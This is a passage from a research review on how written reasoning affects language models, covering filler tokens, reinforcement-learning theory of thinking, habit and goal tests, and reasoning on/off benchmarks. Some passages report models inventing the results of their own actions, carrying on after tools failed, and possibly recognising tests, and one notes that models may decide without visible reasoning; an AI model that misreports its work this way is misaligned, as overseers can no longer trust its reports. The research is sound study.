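A chain of thought records intermediate results and also gives the network more token positions at which to calculate. Researchers can separate these two effects by replacing the words with filler tokens, such as a row of dots, which add positions but record nothing.

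In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a small four-layer transformer on a puzzle called 3SUM. The task is to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero in every digit, ignoring carries. In the list 05, 75, 22, 13, the last three do, because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both equal 10. On lists of 12 three-digit numbers, models that answered immediately scored 66%, which was close to chance, while models that first produced a row of dots scored 100%. Dots can help on this puzzle because the network can add a different pair at each dot, all at the same time, and then look for a third number that completes one of the pairs.

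The models learned to use the dots only under special training, in which half of the examples contained dots and the other half showed the sum of every pair. Models trained on dots alone stayed at about 71% accuracy on longer lists, no better than answering immediately. Training on more natural worked solutions, in which each step depended on earlier results, did not help either. In eight of nine runs, the models failed to apply what they had learned when given dots.

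Filler tokens, such as dots, cannot replace written steps on serial problems. The dots are the same whatever the model calculates, so it cannot feed a result from one dot back into the bottom layer at the next. Pfau and colleagues point out that a transformer stays within TC⁰ even with a polynomial number of dots. On the usual conjecture that TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, that many dots would still not let it follow an arbitrarily long list of rearrangements.

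Earlier commercial models such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from filler, but some later models do. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) tested DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, two large models with no special training with filler, although the prompts included five solved examples containing it. On small systems of equations, filler raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi's from 18% to 36%. The gain was much smaller on some other tasks. When DeepSeek had to recall and add two numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, its accuracy rose from 21% to 24%.

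The researchers then converted the network's activations at the dots into the tokens they most resembled. On the two-fact sums, the first fact appeared at the early dots, the second at later ones, and the total just before the answer. When the model got a sum wrong, both facts were usually still there, but the total was missing.

They also copied the network's internal state at the dots from one question into another. In a task that required adding a numerical fact to a given number, with 100 dots, this moved the first question's answer from about 96th place to 11th in the model's ranking of possible answers to the second. In 13% of cases, the model gave the first question's answer. The network's calculations at the dots therefore influenced its answer, though they were not the only influence. On the equations, the pattern was more like a single forward pass spread over more positions than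 like a written solution.

The evidence on smaller models is less consistent. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* reports gains of up to 12.4 percentage points on multiple-choice questions for a model with 1.7 billion weights, and much smaller gains for larger models. The 12.4-point gain is the best result from many combinations of filler type and length, so it probably overstates what a user could expect. With more than 1,024 filler tokens, accuracy almost always fell to between 20% and 30%, about what random guessing among four options would give.

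If a model can use the positions of filler dots for calculation, it can presumably use the positions of ordinary words in the same way, whatever the words mean. So a gain in accuracy from a chain of thought does not by itself prove that the model uses the written reasoning.

### Thinking as an action that earns nothing

*When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, by Hanna and Corrado, addresses the separate question of when reward would lead a learner to think at all. It starts from the Markov decision process, reinforcement learning's standard description of a task. This adds a discount γ, between 0 and 1, to the situations, actions, probabilities and rewards in the earlier formulas. The discount makes later rewards worth less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 if it comes one step later and 0.81 if two steps later.

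A thought Markov decision process adds thought states and thought actions to a standard Markov decision process. At each step, the learner either acts on the world or takes a thought action, which brings no reward and changes only its thought state. Its next action can depend on both the state of the world and its thought state. For a language model, the thought state is the reasoning it has written so far, and each thought action adds a token to that reasoning. These tokens do not count when a program grades the final answer.

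Hanna and Corrado assume that each thought action has a predictable effect on the thought state, that rewards are never negative, and that some reward can always be reached. If rewards could be negative, a learner might keep thinking only to delay a penalty.

Under these assumptions, an optimal policy never calls for thinking. (A policy is a rule that specifies what to do in every combination of situation and thought state.) Suppose an optimal policy called for k thoughts, followed by behaviour worth v. Because of the delay, that plan would be worth only γᵏ × v at the start. But the policy could instead specify the same behaviour for the initial thought state, which would be worth v. Since v is positive and γ is less than 1, this would be better, so the original policy was not optimal.

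Thinking can still pay while the policy is imperfect. Model-free training improves a policy by comparing the values of the available moves:

value of acting = r + γ × (expected value of the next situation)

value of thinking = γ × (value of the present situation in the new thought state)

Suppose that the discount factor γ is 0.9, the best direct action is worth 0.5, and a thought would lead to a state in which the learner's behaviour is worth 0.8. The thought is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so training selects it. If practice later raises the value of the direct action to 0.8, acting directly becomes better than thinking, which is still worth 0.72. Hanna and Corrado prove that, in general, an improvement step replaces an action with a thought only if the learner already does better in the thought state it leads to than in its current state.

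The same comparison determines when to stop. In the state worth 0.8, a second thought helps only if it leads to a state worth more than 0.8 / 0.9, or about 0.89. This is one way a model could come to meet the fourth condition for deliberative control, which is that it deliberates when doing so is worthwhile.

In a simulation, a learner had to reach the right-hand end of a row of ten positions. Its initial policy moved it away from the goal in one thought state and towards the goal in the other. After one round of improvement, it switched thought states first and then walked to the goal. After four rounds, it walked straight to the goal from nearby positions but still thought first when it was far away. After ten, it no longer thought first from any position. The rats' lever-pressing similarly became habitual with practice, but the learner stopped thinking because it had found the best actions.

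Training can therefore select a thought only if it triggers better behaviour that the learner already has. Hanna and Corrado tested 11 language models for such behaviour by asking them to add five four-digit numbers. Adding the correct partial sums to the prompt raised accuracy in every model, for example from 5% to 96% in Qwen2.5-7B. The experimenters supplied the partial sums, so the test showed that such thoughts would be valuable, but not that the models would produce them unaided.

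The proof that an optimal policy never thinks assumes that a policy can specify the best action for every situation. If the conjecture about circuits is right, a transformer cannot do this for hard serial problems. However long it trains to answer long lists of rearrangements immediately, it will do little better than guessing. With 1,000 instructions and a discount of 0.999, writing out every row correctly is worth 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37, while an immediate answer is worth less than 0.02. Thinking would remain the better choice even after unlimited training. Hanna and Corrado do not draw this conclusion, but they suggest that thinking may be more useful to learners with limited capacity. The limit also applies to models trained to drop their written steps and answer directly, as He and colleagues point out.

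The proof also assumes that additional thinking lowers the return. If training gives every correct answer a score of 1 regardless of its length, γ is effectively 1, and an optimal policy may include any amount of thinking.

### Planning learned by trial and error

Developers train reasoning models with mostly model-free methods. An earlier experiment with a different kind of network is evidence that such methods can teach more than habits. In *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) used a standard model-free algorithm to train a recurrent network, whose internal state carries over from one step to the next. In each episode, the network faced the same kind of problem with different payoffs, and its input included its last action and reward. After the researchers froze the weights, the network still adapted to each new episode because its internal state kept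 track of what had happened so far.

One of the problems was the two-step task, which neuroscientists use to tell planning from stored values. The network chose as a model-based learner would, taking into account where each first choice was likely to lead. When the researchers removed the reward from its input, it performed at chance. Wang and colleagues caution that this pattern has other possible explanations. For instance, the network might have learned a rule that turned recent outcomes directly into the next choice, without looking ahead. Even so, training a network with a model-free method does not guarantee that it will behave like a model-free learner.

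### What training finds

A trained model may perform far worse than the proofs allow. For one set of rearrangements that He and colleagues tested, a fixed-depth method can get every answer right, but networks trained without a chain reached only 25% accuracy on lists of 128 items. Training with a chain can also give poor results. On the version with 60 possible answers, small models trained to write down only some of the intermediate results never rose above chance. Yet a network with the same number of layers could follow about 30 items in one pass if its training included every intermediate result. Larger models also did poorly when the researchers described the problem in words as a series of rotations of an object. Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion weights, was right 62% of the time after four rotations and 29% after eight. With more than eight, it never scored above 7.5%,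 even with its full chain of thought, although writing down the result of each rotation would have been enough to solve the problem.

On easier problems, a model may write more steps than it needs, and only experiments on trained models can show whether it uses them.

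## Psychological tests of goals and habits

The first two conditions for deliberative control require choices to reflect the current value of outcomes and the current effects of actions. Researchers can test a language model for both the way psychologists test animals, without relying on its written explanations.

### The two-step task

The rat experiments compare groups of animals after training has ended. The two-step task, which neuroscientists introduced in 2011, instead gives evidence about planning and stored values each time the player makes a choice. *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (Binz and Schulz, 2022) used a version about space travel. The player boards a spaceship named after planet X or planet Y. It lands on that planet with probability 0.7 and on the other with probability 0.3, and these odds never change. After landing, the player trades with one of two aliens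 there and receives either treasure or junk. Each alien's chance of giving treasure starts between 25% and 75% and drifts slowly, so the player has to keep learning.

A trip is informative when it lands on the less likely planet. Suppose the player boards the ship to X but lands on Y and finds treasure. The player valued both ships and all the aliens at 0.5 before the trip and has a learning rate of 0.2. A model-free player credits the treasure to the ship it boarded, whose value rises to 0.5 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. The ship to Y is still worth 0.5, so the player boards the ship to X again.

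A model-based player credits the treasure to the alien on planet Y, which is now worth 0.6, and then works out which ship is more likely to get there:

ship to X: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53

ship to Y: 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.57

So it switches to the ship to Y, even though the ship to X has just led to treasure. The two kinds of player differ in the same way after an unlikely landing that yields junk.

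| Last trip | Model-free player tends to | Model-based player tends to |
|---|---|---|
| Likely planet, treasure | Repeat the ship | Repeat the ship |
| Likely planet, junk | Switch | Switch |
| Unlikely planet, treasure | Repeat the ship | Switch |
| Unlikely planet, junk | Switch | Repeat the ship |

People usually show a mixture of the two patterns.

### Language models as players

Binz and Schulz had GPT-3 play 200 games of 20 trips each. When a ship landed somewhere unlikely and GPT-3 found treasure, it became less likely to board that ship again. When it found junk after an unlikely landing, it became more likely to. GPT-3 showed this model-based pattern without writing out any reasoning, but it gave the intuitive wrong answer to all three questions of the original Cognitive Reflection Test. Binz and Schulz concluded that there may be no simple answer to whether GPT-3 deliberates.

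The two-step result has a less impressive explanation. The ships have the same names as the planets, and the prompt lists where each earlier trip landed and what the player received. A player could follow the rule of naming the last planet if it gave treasure and the other planet if it didn't. This rule produces every entry in the model-based column without using the 70/30 odds or looking ahead. Another of Binz and Schulz's experiments also gives reason for doubt, because GPT-3 made the same predictions when given two different causal structures linking three substances in wine casks.

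*CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) tested 35 language models on the two-step task and six other psychological experiments. In the two-step task, it measured model-based behavior by how much more a reward encouraged a model to repeat its choice when the choice had led to a likely next state than when it had led to an unlikely one. Larger models were more model-based, and GPT-4 scored well above the human average.

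They then asked five of the models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, to reason before choosing. Telling them to break the problem into smaller steps raised the model-based score by about 65% on average. Telling them to step back and first name the relevant concepts and principles raised it by about 119%. Model-based and model-free players earn the same on average in this version of the task, so the higher model-based scores reflect a change in how the models chose rather than better play.

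This is the most direct evidence that written reasoning makes a language model's choices more model-based, but it is limited. Coda-Forno and colleagues call it an initial observation. The models tested are several generations old, and a model can follow the rule of naming the last planet with treasure as easily in writing as silently. A search of arXiv found no repeat of the comparison with reasoning models from 2025 or 2026.

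Recent work with the two-step task has mostly tested whether models choose as people do. Centaur is a version of Llama 3.1 70B that its developers trained on Psych-101, a collection of more than ten million human decisions from 160 experiments. They presented its ability to predict people's choices as a step towards a unified theory of the mind. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) gave other language models only a description of the task. These models fitted the human data about as well as Centaur, and some of the differences were not statistically significant. Da Pelo and colleagues argue that very different internal processes can produce the same choices, so a close match with human behaviour is weak evidence of a shared mechanism. The same applies to a match with the model-based column.

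### When a working tool stops working

Ye's set-shifting test is closer to how people use language models as agents. It adapts the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a person learns a rule for sorting cards and the experimenter then changes it without warning. Ye replaced the cards with software tools. In the main experiment, a simulated user repeatedly asked an agent to find a meeting time and draft a message. The agent had three groups of five tools for finding a time. All 15 tools did the same job and differed only in name and description, but only one group worked at any moment. Calls to the other groups returned a bare failure message.

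Group A worked for the first 15 requests and group B for the next 25. Ye then split each run into three copies with the same history. In one copy group A started working again, in another group C worked for the first time, and in the third group B continued to work. The third copy is the no-shift control, which shows how the agent would have behaved if nothing had changed, so any difference in the other two comes from the shift. After another 25 requests, Ye split each copy again in the same way. Ye did this 16 times for each of four models.

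DeepSeek-V4-Pro called the working group less often after a shift. In the control, where group B kept working, 86% of the model's calls went to it. When the working group changed, 53% of calls went to group A in the copies where it returned, and 40% went to group C in the copies where it was new.

Ye measured rigidity with the single-routine rate. This is the share of periods after a possible change in which the agent called the same combination of groups at every request. A separate score, set-shifting accuracy, multiplies together the share of calls that went to the working group in each period. Finally, Ye added an instruction to stay with the tool that had just succeeded, switch groups as soon as it failed, and avoid mixing groups.

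| Model | Single-routine rate | Requests completed when group C first worked | Accuracy, usual prompt | Accuracy, added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5 | 66% | 60% | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 66% | 39% | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 50% | 66% | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5.5 | 9% | 87% | 0.14 | 0.86 |

GPT-5.5 had nearly the lowest accuracy under the usual prompt, but it completed the most requests. An agent that calls one working tool and one broken tool for every request has a share of 0.5 in each period, so its accuracy is 0.25 after two shifts and about 0.13 after three, although it completes every request. GPT-5.5 behaved much like this agent. When group A returned, it sent only 52% of its calls to that group but completed all the requests.

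This behavior does not look like a habit, because GPT-5.5 kept using the tool that worked, added others, and varied the combination. Extra calls had no penalty in this test, and they are a sensible precaution when tools have failed before. The number of groups it called also depended on the tool descriptions. In a version with five cloud storage services, GPT-5.5 called all five when they were described as parts of one system, and about one when they were described as competing providers.

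The results for DeepSeek and Gemini look more like habit. DeepSeek had settled on group B before the second shift in 12 of the 16 runs, and Gemini in 10. When they later failed to choose the working group, they nearly always went back to B. MiMo had settled on group B in only 2 of 16 runs, so it seems more likely to have failed because it never learned which group worked. MiMo's results could easily be mistaken for habit without the check on what each model had learned.

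The models wrote reasoning during the test, but in some runs it did not change their routine. In one run, DeepSeek called two tools from group A, wrote "All failed", drafted the message using times from a different tool, and finished. It did the same for the following requests. In another run, MiMo noted one failure after another and increased its calls from three to eight, but never tried group C. More informative error messages, which described a tool as temporarily unavailable, did not improve the accuracy of GPT-5.5 or DeepSeek.

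The added instruction changed the behavior of the two stronger models a great deal. GPT-5.5 was already completing most requests, so much of its improvement must have come from dropping unnecessary calls. Without the instruction, DeepSeek missed group C entirely on 36% of the requests where that group was the working one. With it, this fell to zero, so DeepSeek was able to switch but often did not do so unprompted. The instruction told the models exactly when to switch, so following it required no comparison of consequences. Ye set reasoning effort to medium wherever a model allowed it and did not compare runs with reasoning on and off.

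### Solving the familiar problem instead

A model can also respond to the question itself out of habit. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) altered well-known problems so that the usual solution no longer applied. In its version of a famous puzzle about breeding rabbits, the first pair is permanently infertile, so the number of rabbits never changes. One reasoning model rejected this reading as too trivial, treated the infertility as temporary, and worked out the usual Fibonacci sequence. Another was told that a puzzle was not the Tower of Hanoi, but treated this as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi.

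The collection contains 84 mathematics problems and 80 puzzles. To separate this behaviour from misreading, Jang and colleagues used another language model to check whether the first 15 paragraphs of each answer took the altered condition into account. The scores below are for the puzzle answers that passed this check. Each model has a thinking mode that users can switch on or off.

| Model | Correct, thinking off | Correct, thinking on |
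|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 74% | 38% |
| Qwen3-235B | 74% | 38% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80% | 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70% | 69% |

Thinking mode halved the scores of the two Qwen models, lowered Claude's, and made almost no difference to Gemini's. The prompt included an instruction to reason step by step even with thinking mode off, so the results compare long reasoning with short reasoning.

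Jang and colleagues also compared each paragraph of the reasoning with the solutions to the original and altered problems. In wrong answers, the reasoning became more like the solution to the original problem as it went on. Cutting the reasoning short improved performance on the altered problems but hurt it on the original ones. With a limit of 2,000 tokens, Qwen3-32B's score rose from 33% to 54% on altered competition problems and fell from 75% to 31% on the originals.

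A long chain of thought can therefore be part of the habit. Training has rewarded certain solutions many times, and a model that starts writing one may continue even after noting the condition that rules it out. Some of these answers may instead reflect a reasonable guess that the user mistyped a famous puzzle, since people do make such errors. Telling Qwen3-32B that the problem contained no mistakes only partly improved its scores, so this guess does not explain all of the wrong answers.

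Haq, Chhaya and colleagues (2025), in *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?*, looked for a habit that forms during a task. A mental set is the tendency to keep using a method that has worked before when an easier one is available. In the problem 7 + 5 + 9 = 7 + ?, for example, the 7s cancel, so one addition gives the answer. Someone who has just solved several problems without this shortcut may still add the whole left side and then subtract 7.

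Haq and colleagues gave six shortcut problems and six longer ones to GPT-4o and two Llama models, varying which kind came first. Asking for a chain of thought usually raised accuracy. GPT-4o, for instance, went from two to four correct answers on the six shortcut problems. But correct answers took three steps instead of one. They interpret the extra steps as a mental set. However, the order of the problems did not affect the number of steps, and an order effect would distinguish a mental set from a general preference for writing everything out. With six problems per condition and no reasoning models, the experiment could have missed such an effect.

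### Using an ability towards a goal

A model may fail at a goal because it lacks an ability or because it does not use one it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use its resources and abilities to achieve the goal it has been given, and measure it as follows:

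goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each measurement of a block has a typical error of 10%, but the model can measure any number of times to improve its estimate. The researchers first had the model estimate the height of single blocks and recorded its errors. They then simulated the towers it would build if it estimated heights equally well during the larger task. If random towers averaged 15 cm, the simulated ones 18 cm and the model's own 17 cm, the score would be (17 − 15) / (18 − 15), or about 0.67.

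All the models took fewer measurements when measuring was part of the larger task, and most scored below 1 on this task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full use of their abilities. In a related task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, went ahead without doing so, and built a worse arrangement than it could have. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but not to the level its measuring ability allowed.

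Everitt and colleagues suggest that a model that stops early may be balancing the user's goal against goals it acquired in training, such as keeping its output short. If so, stopping early could also be goal-directed, but towards a different goal. They also tried reasoning models, but these models often invented the results of their own actions, which prevented a systematic test.

"Goal-directed" means something different here than in the rat experiments. A rat that presses a lever out of habit while the food is still good makes full use of its abilities, so it would score 1. The score falls only when a habit gets a worse result than the animal could have achieved. The score therefore measures how well behaviour serves a goal, not whether the behaviour would change if the goal did.

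### Models have read about these tests

Unlike rats, language models have probably been trained on descriptions of every experiment above and of how people behave in them. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) uses two sets of human two-step data from Psych-101, one of 51,500 trials and one of 40,000. A model trained on such records could learn the typical sequence of choices without learning to plan.

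Small changes to a prompt can expose a model's reliance on habit. Binz and Schulz gave GPT-3 a famous puzzle about which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. It chose the right cards, A and 7, when the prompt listed them as A, K, 4 and 7. When the prompt listed 4 and 7 first, it chose A and K, although the order doesn't affect the correct answer.

*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) examined 43 studies that applied psychiatric terms to machines or tried to produce comparable states in them. None had ruled out that the machine was extrapolating from its training text. In one study, GPT-4 scored as more anxious on a questionnaire after reading about a traumatic event, but it may only have continued the text as an anxious person would.

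Schulz and Scheuber propose asking other models to predict an experiment's result from its materials. If they predict it correctly, the result could reflect either a real change in the tested model or a continuation of familiar text. If they predict it incorrectly and the result holds up over repeated runs, the tested model's internals deserve a closer look. Schulz and Scheuber also distinguish between describing a state to a model and producing it through the consequences of the model's own actions. Ye's test does the second. Ye also searched the models' reasoning for signs that they recognised an experiment, and found explicit references in none of DeepSeek's 35,095 passages and 37 of MiMo's 44,240. A model could still recognise the test without mentioning it.

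This problem is serious for anyone who wants to show that a language model uses the same process as a person, but the first two conditions for deliberative control don't require this. A model that has learned from books to avoid worthless outcomes is still choosing according to current worth if it avoids them with tools and rewards it has never encountered. The experimenter therefore has to make the situation new enough that the model cannot simply repeat a known answer.

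### A devaluation test with reasoning on and off

None of these experiments is a devaluation test. Schulz and Scheuber sketch one for a language-model agent, but a search of arXiv found no study that had run one with reasoning on and off. Such a study could be modeled on the rat experiments.

The experimenter would start with identical copies of a model whose reasoning can be switched off. Each copy has two tools with meaningless names, "dorn" and "velt". One produces blue tokens and the other red, each worth one point. Reinforcement learning on these points changes the weights until each copy uses both tools reliably. Some copies should train longer than others, and some with only one tool at a time, since overtraining and a lack of choice both produced habits in the earlier experiments.

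In a new conversation, half the copies then read that blue tokens are now worthless, and the other half read that red tokens are. The conversation does not mention which tool produces which color. Each copy then chooses a tool several times, and the tools only confirm receipt of each request. As in the rat experiments, the copies get no new evidence about the rewards, so they have to combine what they learned about the tools in training with what they have just read about the tokens. Half of each group chooses with reasoning on and half with reasoning off.

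The result is how often a model chooses a tool when the other tool's token is worthless, minus how often it chooses that tool when the tool's own token is worthless. Suppose these rates are 90% and 10% with reasoning on, a difference of 80 percentage points, and 60% and 45% with reasoning off, a difference of 15. The model's choices would then follow the tokens' current worth much more closely when it wrote out its reasoning. A third condition, with filler dots in place of words, could show whether the extra output length alone explains the improvement.

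Before counting a failure as a habit, the experimenter should ask each copy, after it has made its choices, which token each tool produces and which token is worthless. A copy that cannot answer has forgotten or misread something. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) likewise begins with tests of ability, because a model that cannot do a task will look as though it has no goal. Only a copy that answers both questions correctly and still chooses the worthless token behaves like Adams's overtrained rats.

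The experimenter could test the second condition on the same copies. Both tokens would stay at one point each, but the experimenter would offer a bonus for blue ones and announce that each tool now produces the token the other used to produce. A model that chooses actions by their current results would switch tools at once.

An easier version of the test would put the training trials in the prompt instead of changing the model's weights. The prompt would then show which tool produced which token, so the model could pass by looking up the answer. Failing would therefore be more informative than passing.

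## Answers with and without written reasoning

Researchers have often compared models' answers with and without written reasoning, mostly on questions that have a right answer. They give a model the same questions twice, once letting it write out its reasoning and once requiring it to answer immediately. Some researchers also stop the model's reasoning after a set number of tokens.

Experimenters can keep a model from reasoning in several ways. They can prompt it to answer at once, and many recent models have a reasoning switch or a choice of effort levels. If a model always reasons, they can insert an empty reasoning section into its output so that it goes straight to the answer. All these methods leave the weights unchanged. Some studies instead compare two models from one developer, such as DeepSeek-R1, which reasons, and DeepSeek-V3, which does not. A difference between those two could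 come from their training as well as from the written steps.

### Where writing helps

Written reasoning brings the clearest gains in mathematics and logic. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, gathered 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers. Writing out the steps raised the average score by 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words, by 12.3 on mathematics and by 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average rose only from 56.1 to 56.8. Their own tests of 14 models showed the same pattern. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, as much as 95% of the gain came from items with an equals sign in the question or the model's output.

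Sprague and colleagues also split mathematical and logical problems into two stages. The model first turns the problem into equations or a formal plan, then works out the result. Written reasoning helped mainly with the second stage, though an ordinary solver program did that stage better. This fits the theory, since working out a result often takes a series of steps that depend on one another. Because the gains come mainly from working out results, the largest ones provide little evidence about how a model decides what to do.

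Those models reasoned because they were prompted to. Developers have since trained models to reason, and reasoning raises these models' scores on broader tests too. In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) stopped Qwen3-14B's reasoning at different points on 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the exam with ten options per question. The model got 50.4% right with no reasoning, 60.0% after 512 tokens, 70.8% after 2,048 and 76.6% after 8,192, and letting it finish added almost nothing.

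*Exstill* (Wei et al., 2026) reports that raising the effort setting of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 25 to 100 lifts its average on eight reasoning tests from 67.1% to 76.3%, but uses about two and a half times as many tokens.

### Where it harms

Theory-of-mind questions are about what someone in a story knows, believes or wants. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on three sets of these questions. HiToM has stories with deceptive characters and questions about beliefs up to four levels deep, such as where Anna thinks Ben thinks Carla thinks Dan thinks the milk is. ToMATO uses conversations, and ToMBench covers a wide range of mental states. The Qwen3 models allow the most direct comparison, because the same weights can run with reasoning on or off.

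| Test | Qwen3-8B, off | Qwen3-8B, on | Qwen3-32B, off | Qwen3-32B, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiToM | 55.8% | 48.1% | 58.6% | 68.0% |
| ToMATO | 70.5% | 64.8% | 73.2% | 71.4% |
| ToMBench | 67.4% | 72.9% | 75.4% | 77.5% |

Reasoning helped both models on ToMBench and hurt both on ToMATO. On HiToM it helped the larger model and hurt the smaller one. OpenAI's o3 got 83.8% of HiToM right at its lowest effort setting and 69.3% at its highest.

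Gong and colleagues attribute much of the loss to overlong reasoning. On HiToM, DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers clustered at 8,000 to 10,000 characters, and stopping Qwen3-8B after 1,500 tokens raised its score from 48.1% to 70.6%. But they also limited outputs to 2,048 tokens, roughly 8,000 to 9,000 characters of English, wherever a model allowed it. Some of the wrong answers may therefore come from reasoning that was cut off by the limit, and forcing an earlier answer would fix those too.

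Reasoning can also change how a model interprets a sentence. Someone who hears that some students passed usually concludes that not all did, although the sentence is logically true even if they all passed. In *Entertain, then Cancel*, Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked models what the speaker of such a sentence meant. In Qwen3-32B, reasoning cut the share of "not all" readings of "some" by 51 percentage points and the share of "not both" readings of "or" by 47. GPT-5's shares shifted by 21 and 19 points between its lowest and highest reasoning effort. Of 40 open models, 30 read at least one of the two words more literally with reasoning. DeepSeek-V4, however, read "some" less literally with reasoning.

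The models often got better at interpreting indirect replies, such as "I wore gloves" in answer to "Did you leave fingerprints?", so they didn't become more literal about everything. On one set of these replies, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose by 17.5 points.

Qwen3-8B shifted from the everyday reading of "some" to the literal one when it reasoned for longer. Compared with no reasoning, it gave the everyday reading 37 points more often after 128 tokens and 22 points less often after 1,024. The later, strictly logical reading would suit a logic exam but not a question about what a speaker meant.

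### How much a model can do without writing

In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (June 2026), Ward, Gould, Woodruff and their co-authors measured what models can do without any written reasoning. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, coding, general knowledge and tool use. They used prompts and output restrictions to keep the models from writing anything before their answers.

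To put such different tasks on one scale, they estimated how long each question takes a person with a calculator, pencil and paper. Some of these times came from existing data and some from small trials, and Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the rest. The researchers then fitted a curve to each model's results. It can be written as:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon, the value of t at which its chance of success is 50%. If h were 3 minutes and b were 1, the model would succeed on 80% of tasks that take a person 45 seconds and on 20% of those that take 12 minutes.

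GPT-5.5, the newest model in the study, had a horizon of about three minutes. The horizon without reasoning has doubled about every 373 days since 2019. The research organisation METR had earlier found that the horizon for software tasks with reasoning doubled every 182 days. Over two years, the first rate multiplies the horizon by about 4 and the second by about 16. Ward and colleagues conclude that most of the progress since GPT-4 has come from written reasoning.

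The gap between the two rates is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the first doubling time runs from 167 to 691 days, which includes the second doubling time of 182 days, and the two measurements used different tasks. However, a second measure of difficulty supports slow growth without reasoning. The researchers recorded the fewest reasoning tokens that o3-mini, an older reasoning model, needed to solve each question. By that measure, GPT-5.5 can solve questions without written reasoning that take o3-mini about 1,500 tokens. This figure has doubled every 437 days, with an interval of 341 to 571 days.

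When the answer is a single token, the model has to do all of this work in one pass through its layers. But work that takes a person three minutes doesn't necessarily require a long series of steps inside the network. The person may spend the time recalling facts that the network retrieves at once, or doing calculations one after another that the network does in parallel.

Ward and colleagues think three minutes might be enough for a one-off decision, such as whether to comply with an instruction or which of several visible options to take. A model may therefore be able to make such choices without writing out a comparison.

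### Practice without deliberation

People can turn a deliberate act into a habit through practice, as when someone learning to type no longer has to look for each key. Developers can attempt something similar with a language model by collecting answers that a model reached by reasoning, deleting the reasoning, and training a model to give those answers directly. Where this works, training has moved the calculation from the text into the weights, though the number of layers limits how much can be moved.

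In *TuringSpace*, Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested a related kind of practice. They built 125 kinds of visual puzzle that a model solves by clicking and dragging on a web page, for instance by moving vehicles out of a red car's way. The small model Qwen3.5-9B solved 1.6% of the puzzles with reasoning off and 2.4% with reasoning on. After the researchers trained it on 55,000 solutions that contained only the moves, it solved 33.1% with reasoning still off. Kimi K3, a model more than 250 times its size, solved 32.0% while writing about 24,000 reasoning tokens per attempt.

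The programs that generated the puzzles also supplied these solutions, so the small model never practised anything it had first worked out by reasoning. Yet it learned more than fixed sequences of moves. The test puzzles had new layouts and objects, and the model also improved on seven other benchmarks, including a gain of 9.9 points on questions about videos of real rooms.

A trained response that transfers this well can look goal-directed. The rat experiments suggest testing this by changing the goal in a familiar setup. If the model had to keep the red car in but still cleared a path for it, its moves would be a habit in the strict sense.

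### *The Illusion of Thinking*

The best-known evidence against reasoning models meeting the fourth condition, deliberating when it is worth the extra computation, comes from *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Apple. They used four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise step by step. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles its length. The other puzzles involved swapping rows of checkers, ferrying pairs of people across a river, and rearranging stacks of blocks.

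They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, and found three ranges of difficulty:

- On easy puzzles, the versions without reasoning did as well or better, and used fewer tokens.
- On puzzles of medium difficulty, reasoning helped.
- On hard puzzles, accuracy fell to zero with or without it.

The same pattern appeared when the researchers gave both versions the same total number of tokens, so extra computation alone does not explain the advantage on medium puzzles.

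The models at first reasoned more as the puzzles got harder. They began to reason less near the point where their accuracy collapsed, although they were mostly well below their limit of 64,000 tokens. The drop was largest in o3-mini and smaller in Claude. Even when given a correct algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi, the models failed at about the same number of disks. On easy puzzles, Claude often found the right solution early but kept exploring wrong ones, which researchers call overthinking.

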